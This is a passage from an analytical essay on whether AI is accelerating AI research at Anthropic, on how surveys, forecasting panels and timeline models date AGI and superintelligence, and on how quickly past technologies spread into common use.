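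The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that each contributor added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. People also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another.

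The most dramatic estimate is also the least reliable. Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The estimates came from interviews and informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains are not the same as gains for the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

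Ryan Greenblatt suggested a test for such claims in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If AI makes staff four times as productive, it should be worth as much to the company as having everyone think, write, code and hold meetings at four times normal speed without AI. He thought it very unlikely that Anthropic was getting that much from AI. A claim of 12 times is much harder to support, because AI would have to be worth as much as everyone working at 12 times normal speed.

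### Why a large gain for one person is a smaller gain overall

Suppose a researcher used to spend half their time coding, and AI now lets them produce eight times as much code but doesn't help with the rest of their work. In the simplest economic model, which Kwa uses, their total output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.83.

This estimate does not depend much on how easily coding can replace other work. If it is a poor replacement, researchers would have moved most of their time to other tasks, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI made coding more than 20 times faster. If it is a good replacement, they would now spend nearly all their time coding, and a speed-up of about four would be enough. Across a wide range of assumptions, Kwa gets a gain in total output of 2.75 to 2.91. If AI helps less with important code than with routine code, the gain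 falls to 2.33 to 2.66.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute has an exponent of 0.45. If compute stays the same, 2.83 times the labour makes algorithms improve 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55).

Better algorithms are only one source of growth in effective compute, accounting for about 45% of it based on Genewein and colleagues' growth rates. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, to 1.77 times its previous rate, overall progress becomes 0.45 × 1.77 + 0.55 = 1.35 times as fast. The table also shows the results if algorithms account for 75%, and if AI uses 1.83 times as many lines of code for the same job, which is Kwa's rough central estimate.

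| | Code at face value | Code adjusted for extra lines |
|---|---|---|
| Useful code | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| One researcher's total output | 2.83 times | 2.09 times |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 1.77 times | 1.50 times |
| Overall pace, if algorithms supply 45% of growth | 1.35 times | 1.23 times |
| Overall pace, if algorithms supply 75% of growth | 1.58 times | 1.38 times |

An eightfold increase in code may therefore mean overall progress is only 25% to 50% faster. The example assumes AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the researcher's other work 1.3 times as productive, the researcher's gain would rise from 2.83 times to 3.22 times.

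In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from a doubling of overall progress and works backward to how much AI must be helping researchers. She works at METR but not on this assessment. Algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, she thinks the figure may now be about ten.

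That is close to the 12 times that employees report. The agreement is only mild support, because the polls are weak and Cotra assumes that AI caused the whole doubling. The code figures from the spring are too low to explain a doubling. Either the newer models help far more than the spring ones did, or something besides AI has contributed.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic removed METR's main reasons for that figure, so readers have less reason to trust it than the 1.9 figure. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. Employees said AI mostly assists human researchers and does little research entirely by itself, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

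METR is confident that the company did not speed up by increasing training compute more quickly. But companies also use compute for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more of it when they become more productive. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share of the speedup below 50%.

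Under Greenblatt's formula, if research labour and experimental compute both rise by the same factor, 55% of the gain comes from labour. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%. Crediting AI with the extra compute too is reasonable when explaining the past year, since the company might not have bought it otherwise. But the lower figure is a better guide to what AI could do if chips became scarce.

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. He added that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders usually estimated. This supports METR's view that training compute was not the cause, and makes the 75% row in the table more plausible than the 45% row.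 But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits Tadepalli's argument. Algorithms can also improve quickly whether people or AI systems find the improvements.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the reason. In April 2026 the company said the speed-up was "well short" of a sustained doubling. In August it reported that AI had made research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By early November it was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

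METR thinks Anthropic may have been slow to recognise the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra interprets the November assessment to mean that Anthropic has now passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The estimate of 1.9 is too close to 2, and the range around it too wide, to settle yet a forecast that depends on whether the pace has doubled.

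### A different result at Google DeepMind

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

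A month later, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Both statements can be true, because AI can be a major factor without speeding up progress if it supplies much of the extra effort a company needs to keep up its pace as research gets harder. Kavukcuoglu's remark is also harder to test than the October report, which was at least based on a measured trend.

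DeepMind's steady index is the best reason not to assume that what happened at Anthropic is happening everywhere. Anthropic may use AI better than DeepMind does, it may have been catching up, or the two indexes may measure different things. Outsiders can't tell which, because neither company has published enough data to put the indexes on the same scale.

### Telling a lasting acceleration from a temporary one

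If an index normally rises 10 points a year, a single breakthrough worth 9 extra points would make one year's rise 19 points, or 1.9 times the usual rate. The next year's rise would be 10 again. In a lasting acceleration, the index would rise about 19 points in the second year too. If AI were speeding up its own improvement, the index would rise more than that in the second year.

Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single large jump at Claude Mythos, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but argues that the newer unreleased models rule it out. Those models do make a single jump less likely. However, they finished training between July and October, so they extend the trend by only a few months.

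Even a lasting acceleration can come from people discovering a better method rather than from AI doing research, because the pace may stay high until they have exhausted that method. Epoch AI found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of capability, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

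If AI is causing the speedup, its help has to keep growing to sustain it, because the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, as Cotra points out. A one-time tenfold gain in labour would gradually lose its effect as ideas became harder to find. METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

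The case for a lasting, AI-driven acceleration would be stronger if progress stayed fast even when a company stopped increasing the rate at which it adds experimental compute. It would also be stronger if AI completed longer pieces of real work inside companies, experts started to find its research designs useful, and other developers' indexes sped up too. The case would be much weaker if Anthropic's index slowed once the company had caught up with its rivals, or rose only on tasks that a computer can mark.

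A forecaster could set the main test now by asking whether the best models from all developers will improve at least 1.5 times as fast from October 2026 to October 2027 as they did before October 2025. An independent group would choose the index for measuring this and fix its tests and method of analysis in advance. The threshold is slightly above the 1.4 times found in METR's data when other companies' models are included, so progress at the past year's pace would fall just short.

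## How to use surveys, forecasting panels and timeline models

Measurements from inside AI companies show how fast AI is improving, but they do not give a date for AGI or ASI. People usually get dates from surveys of researchers, panels of forecasters, or computer models that extend current trends. All three rest on human judgement, even the models, because the people who build them have to choose many of the inputs.

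### A survey that asked how soon superintelligence would follow

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that is still useful because Müller and Bostrom asked directly about the gap between AGI and superintelligence. Respondents had to assume that a machine would one day be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then estimate the chance that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years or 30 years of that point. The median estimates were 10% for two years and 75% for 30.

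This is a lower bar than ASI, so the same people would presumably have given ASI a smaller chance.

The answers also depended heavily on who replied. Müller and Bostrom received 170 responses from 549 invitations, and 72 of them came from people who had attended two conferences on AGI and its risks. That group's median for 30 years was 90%. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors replied, and their median was 50%. The overall figure of 75% is therefore partly a result of who chose to answer, since AGI enthusiasts were keener to do so. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not responded, but only three answered, too few to show what the rest believed.

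### How wording can move a date by decades

Later surveys reached far more researchers, but a bigger sample does not fix an ambiguous question. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all labour. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. Some people think a job involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility when something goes wrong, but that hardly explains a difference of 69 years. More likely, many respondents had no settled date in mind, and the wording of the question influenced the date they gave.

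Müller and Bostrom also warned that predictions of human-level AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them. Their respondents' median was 2040, about 27 years away at the time, and the 2047 date was 24 years away in 2023. The definitions differ, so the comparison is imprecise, but habit is probably part of the reason the date stayed about 25 years away during a decade of rapid progress.

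### What a standing panel of forecasters expects

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier forecasts. Many participants answer repeatedly, so the institute can see when they change their minds.

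The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the dates the panel gave for AGI in spring 2026. Its definition of AGI is stricter than DeepMind's. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks.

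The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If they did agree by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional, so the overall chance by then is roughly 80% of 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 if the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. By the same arithmetic, the chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20%, and the chance of it being an ordinary part of life by then would have to be lower.

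The expert median was once again 24 years away. The panel's shorter-range forecasts show how the groups differ:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI can do with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Worldwide capacity of very large data centres by the end of 2030 | 92 gigawatts | 86 gigawatts | 83 gigawatts |
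| Expected impact of AI by 2040, on a 10-point scale | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |

On the impact scale, 8 corresponds to a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, superforecasters raised their estimates by 0.39 points in nine months, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Superforecasters and experts now give similar forecasts on most questions, and both expect faster progress than the public does.

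The panel's record so far suggests that it underestimates how quickly AI test scores will rise. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. The set contained only 15 problems, so this was five correct answers, but the institute had found similar underestimates on three other tests. While the spring survey was still open, METR measured a Claude Mythos preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, almost what the panel expected for the end of the year.

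These misses are a reason to move the panel's AGI dates earlier, but it is unclear by how much, because AI improves fastest on problems whose answers a computer can check. The panel also gave its AGI dates before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so a forecaster using them in December 2026 should treat them as forecasts made in the spring.

### A predicted vote is not a probability

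In LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, the institute described three possible worlds at the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. It asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each one as the best match to reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes differs from a probability. Suppose one forecaster is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 30% chance of a transformation so obvious that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 70% chance that nobody will. Both could reasonably answer 30%, although the first is certain that most of the panel won't choose "rapid". By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose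 the rapid scenario.

The critics also objected that even the slow scenario included a great deal of progress. AI could handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes could load a dishwasher. Panellists could not choose a slower scenario. A co-author of the report replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached that scenario. That is a fair answer for careful respondents, but calling so much progress "slow" may still influence what others regard as normal.

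The 2026 AGI question avoids the voting problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. The answer still depends on what future panellists call AGI.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes the best-known timeline models. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and go from superhuman coders to ASI within months, all in 2027. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028 by the time the scenario came out, and some of his co-authors expected it later, but many readers took the scenario for the group's central forecast.

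In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which summarises a Guardian story, gives the group's new date for superintelligence as 2034. In February the group judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

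In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then forecast earlier dates than before for an Automated Coder, mainly because the length of software tasks that AI could complete was doubling faster than they had thought. An Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

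| Date of forecast | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | A scenario with superhuman coders and ASI in 2027 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated Coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland); ASI in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) or January 2030 (Lifland) |
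| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: probably in 2027, according to all of them |

A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone comes later than an Automated Coder, so Lifland's expectations moved forward by more than two years between August and November.

### What goes into the models

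The April forecast relied on METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete, but it is hard to know what length would be enough to replace all programmers. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length AI can complete doubles every four months, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier, without any improvement in AI.

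For this reason Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred a different starting point, which is how much faster AI makes software engineers. If AI makes them twice as fast, the "uplift" is 2. In their simplest model, the part of the uplift above 1 keeps doubling at a steady pace:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The logarithm of 19 to base 2 is about 4.25, so the Automated Coder is 21 months away and arrives in May 2028. Changing one number at a time shows how much depends on each:

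| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | Spring 2030 |

The required uplift makes little difference, though it sounds the most speculative. The current uplift matters far more. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04, from a METR study, as about the lowest plausible value, while Anthropic's staff had estimated 4 in a survey. With a current uplift of 4, the milestone would be only 13 months away.

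Extrapolations from task length, uplift and company revenue gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the extrapolations all track the same few companies and Kokotajlo had to choose the settings for each. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have subconsciously favoured settings that confirmed what they already thought.

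METR's report on Anthropic prompted the November revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from it that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a chance below 4% that this would happen by November. They made new forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher in six ways:

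| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability-index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
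| Use a simple model of a software-only explosion by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the full AI Futures Model and keep only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The problem is clearest in the last method. If a model implies that an event is very unlikely and the event seems to happen, either something rare has occurred or the model is wrong. Keeping only the simulations that fit the event assumes that the model is still sound in those unusual cases. The group looked for the cause of its error but reached no firm conclusion.

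Most of these methods also use data from Anthropic, so they share the weaknesses of that data. If Anthropic's true pace were 1.3 times the old one, which is the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would account for a 1.24-fold speed-up. Much of the case for such a large revision would then disappear.

The group's forecasts have value despite the swings. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something important, and the group publishes its reasoning and its mistakes. But no decision should rest only on a median that can move by two years in a season. The ranges have held up better. In August all three authors gave at least a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, while Lifland's 80% range ran to October 2070. A reader who used those ranges would have been prepared for November's news.

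Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, a condition that headlines tend to leave out. Its November dates also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they are not forecasts of what will happen if governments or companies intervene.

### What prominent individuals expect

Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, said in November 2026 that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down. By superintelligence he meant systems much better than humans at almost everything. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his reasons: AI had become much better at research in mathematics and computer science, METR's findings suggested that the pace of progress had doubled, and automation could rapidly increase the labour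 available for AI research. Christiano also said that his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed many AI industry leaders, said in October that systems matching humans in every cognitive domain were a couple of years away, according to HotAir's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026). In The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, he predicts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. That would be well beyond AGI in DeepMind's sense but short of ASI.

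In October, Demis Hassabis estimated that AGI was two to three years away, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has given a target instead of a probability. He said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and might completely fail, HotNews.ro reports. These men see unreleased models, so their views are worth knowing, but their companies benefit when investors expect AGI soon.

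Others think the November forecasts go too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thinks many people are now correcting for evidence they should have taken seriously months ago. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if, without any slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

More thorough sceptics often focus on how quickly AI will change society rather than how quickly its capabilities will improve. Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk management, argued in January that AI's performance is uneven and that the inertia of the real world will delay any complete change in society. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, similarly argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly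 put everyone out of work, because whether people can use AI in practice depends on much besides its capability. These are good reasons to doubt that AGI will quickly become part of daily life. They are much less relevant to when a company might build ASI, and Narayanan treats recursive self-improvement as a serious possibility that could break with past patterns.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, dismissed the *AI 2027* scenario as fiction. Several of its predicted dates did turn out to be too early, but progress in 2026 has made its central mechanism, AI speeding up AI research, harder to dismiss.

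### Working out the chance of ASI by 2040

Most of these forecasts concern either the arrival of AGI or the gap between AGI and ASI. To estimate the probability of ASI by the end of 2040, a forecaster has to combine the two. The forecaster divides the years into periods, multiplies the chance that AGI arrives in each period by the chance that ASI follows before the deadline if AGI arrives then, and adds up the results.

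The slow case uses LEAP's dates for AGI and Müller and Bostrom's survey for the gap between AGI and superintelligence. LEAP's figures imply about a 22% chance of AGI by 2040, but how that chance is split between the periods is a guess.

The middle case uses estimates from *My AI Opinions*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He gives a 25% chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He takes superintelligence to mean a system that, given laboratories and factories, could advance technology by a century in one year. He gives a 25% chance that it follows within two years, 50% within ten and 75% within fifty.

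The fast case starts with a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, the midpoint of the 35–65% range that Lifland and colleagues gave for AI able to automate all white-collar work by then. The other numbers in the fast case are illustrative. Where a source gives only a few points, the table uses straight-line estimates between them. Each cell shows the chance of AGI first, then the chance that ASI follows in time.

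| AGI arrives | Typical time left | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 13 years | 2% × 36% | 25% × 52% | 50% × 90% |
| 2028–2034 | 9.5 years | 8% × 27% | 25% × 48% | 35% × 85% |
| 2035–2040 | 3 years | 12% × 12% | 14% × 28% | 5% × 70% |
| **ASI by the end of 2040** | | **4%** | **29%** | **78%** |

In the middle case, the three products are 13%, 12% and 4%, which add up to 29%. To see which input matters most, each set of AGI dates can be paired with each set of gaps:

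| | Slow gap | Middle gap | Fast gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow AGI** | 4% | 8% | 17% |
| **Middle AGI** | 17% | 29% | 54% |
| **Fast AGI** | 28% | 44% | 78% |

Overall, the date of AGI matters more than the gap. Someone who starts with the slow case reaches 28% by adopting the fast AGI dates, but only 17% by adopting the fast gap. If AGI probably won't arrive before 2040, even a very short gap can't raise the answer much. But the gap matters a lot to anyone who already expects AGI soon, because with the fast AGI dates, the answer ranges from 28% to 78% depending on the gap alone.

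The calculation treats the two inputs as independent, which they probably are not. If AI is already speeding up research, AGI is likely to come early and ASI to follow quickly. In the extreme case, where an earlier AGI always means a shorter gap to ASI, the middle estimate rises from 29% to about 43%. The 4% may also be too low, because LEAP's AGI is more capable than the machine in Müller and Bostrom's question and would leave less to be done to reach ASI.

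Forecasters have also studied the gap between AGI and ASI much less than the date of AGI, and the survey in the slow case is more than 13 years old. AI forecasters might eventually help. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But the probability of ASI within five years of AGI is a conditional question, and AI did significantly worse on those when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts Alexander consulted also thought AI still trailed the top superforecasters.

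## How long a working technology takes to become ordinary

Even if a company builds AGI on one of these dates, the everyday-AGI forecast depends on how quickly people adopt it. Diffusion is the spread of a working technology from first use to common use, and the adoption lag is the time between when a technology works and when it is in common use. For many of the most important technologies of the past two centuries, that lag lasted decades, but the everyday-AGI forecast allows only until the end of 2039.

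### From invention to common use

In *Time for a Change*, a history of how technologies spread, Grübler distinguishes an invention, which shows that something can work, from the first practical product. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago showed in 1942 that people could control nuclear fission. The United States had a commercial nuclear power station 16 years later, and about forty years after that, more than a hundred reactors supplied about 20% of the country's electricity. Major innovations typically took 15 to 40 years to get from invention to product. AI has been much faster at this step. Researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later.

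The later steps involve many more people. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, divides the process into four stages, each with its own measurements and its own causes of delay:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Product | An AI code editor | Trials of whether it helps people | Unreliability, and the last details that real work requires |
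| Early use | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A technology comes into common use once people and organizations have adapted to it enough. A benchmark score is a poor guide to later stages such as adoption and adaptation. AI can pass the bar exam, but practicing law is different from answering exam questions. Slow adoption can also slow invention, because developers learn from what happens when people use a product. Narayanan gives this as one reason self-driving cars took decades.

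### The S-curve

Use of a new technology usually grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of new users. The standard description is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k × (t − t₀)))

Here y is the share of people using the technology at time t, and L is the saturation level, where growth stops. The growth constant k sets the speed, and t₀ is the midpoint, when use reaches half of L. If k is 0.5, use grows by about 65% a year at first.

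A common measure of speed is the time it takes for use to grow from 10% to 90% of L. The exponential term equals 9 at the 10% point and one-ninth at the 90% point, so the time between them is 2 × ln 9 ÷ k, or about 4.4 ÷ k. Grübler puts this time at 31 years for American canals, 55 for railways and 64 for surfaced roads, but only 12 for cars replacing horses. These figures correspond to values of k between 0.07 and 0.37.

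The curve is much better at describing a finished spread than at predicting one that has just begun. Suppose that 1% of workers use a new AI tool. Use could level off at 20% with a k of 0.55, or at 80% with a k of 0.5.

| Years later | Levels off at 20% | Levels off at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 9.0% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 18.6% | 52.2% |
| 15 | 19.9% | 76.7% |

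The difference between these two futures would be too small to detect in any ordinary survey for the first three years, but by year ten one has nearly three times as many users as the other.

In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) tested the problem by simulation. They took five slightly inaccurate measurements from the early part of a curve whose true final level was 1, estimated that level, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, but its closeness to 1 is little evidence of accuracy. They had allowed only levels between 0 and 2, so a guess made without any data would have averaged exactly 1.

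Estimates of the final level made before the curve's midpoint tend to be about twice the current level, whatever the true figure is. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating them as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to slow early. Better statistics cannot solve another problem, which is that the first users are often enthusiasts whose behaviour may reveal nothing about everyone else. A technology also does not have to complete its curve. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues that S-curves are patterns in past data, not laws or causes.

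### Why electricity and the internet took so long

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David reported that electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and that it took roughly two more decades to reach half. If saturation was close to 100%, growth from 5% to 50% in 21 years gives a k of 0.14, so the rise from 10% to 90% would take about 31 years, the same as for canals.

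Electric motors worked well long before most factories used them. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a single large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved relatively little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. Rearranging them often required a new building, and owners were reluctant to scrap steam equipment that still ran. According to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first station.

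The internet needed less construction, but in the 1990s a household still had to buy a computer and pay for a slow connection to a web with few sites. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes how prices fell and websites multiplied while people learned to use the internet at work or at a friend's house. Offices took longer to adapt. It took a few decades for most knowledge work to depend on the internet, as it does now, and Narayanan points out that the effect on productivity was small.

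Chatbots avoid most of the early delay because people already own the computers and phones needed to use them. Companies that want more from chatbots than faster emails still face something like the factory owner's problem of rearranging the work.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to follow the same pattern. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they predict profound changes that take decades.

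Their central claim is that AI affects society when people put it to use, not when a laboratory develops it. Many of the limits on its use come from laws, habits and the time organisations need to change. An AI system cannot remove these limits by improving its own design, so they think even recursive self-improvement would not make the effects sudden. If they are right, the pace of change depends more on diffusion than on capability, and evidence against their view would have to come from how people use AI, not from the release of a more capable model.

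They concede that recursive self-improvement could prove them wrong, but in 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near it. METR's assessment of Anthropic makes that judgement look too confident, although it doesn't show that offices will reorganise faster.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of any argument from the first few years, and it applies equally to people who expect rapid diffusion because chatbots caught on quickly.

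### A billion users and a few per cent of working hours

ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users far faster than Instagram or Netflix did. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the comparison misleading because it mostly counts curious people trying something new, and they note that ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users a year later. But curiosity cannot explain how many people have since come to use it every week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gave a total of 1.2 billion for the company in September 2026.

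*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 31% of American adults said they interacted with AI several times a day. Use varies widely by country. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that over half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but under 10% do in many poorer countries.

However, a weekly user may ask only one question a week. Narayanan and Kapoor considered it significant that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. At least part of the barrier was having to choose a model from a menu, and OpenAI removed that step with one product update.

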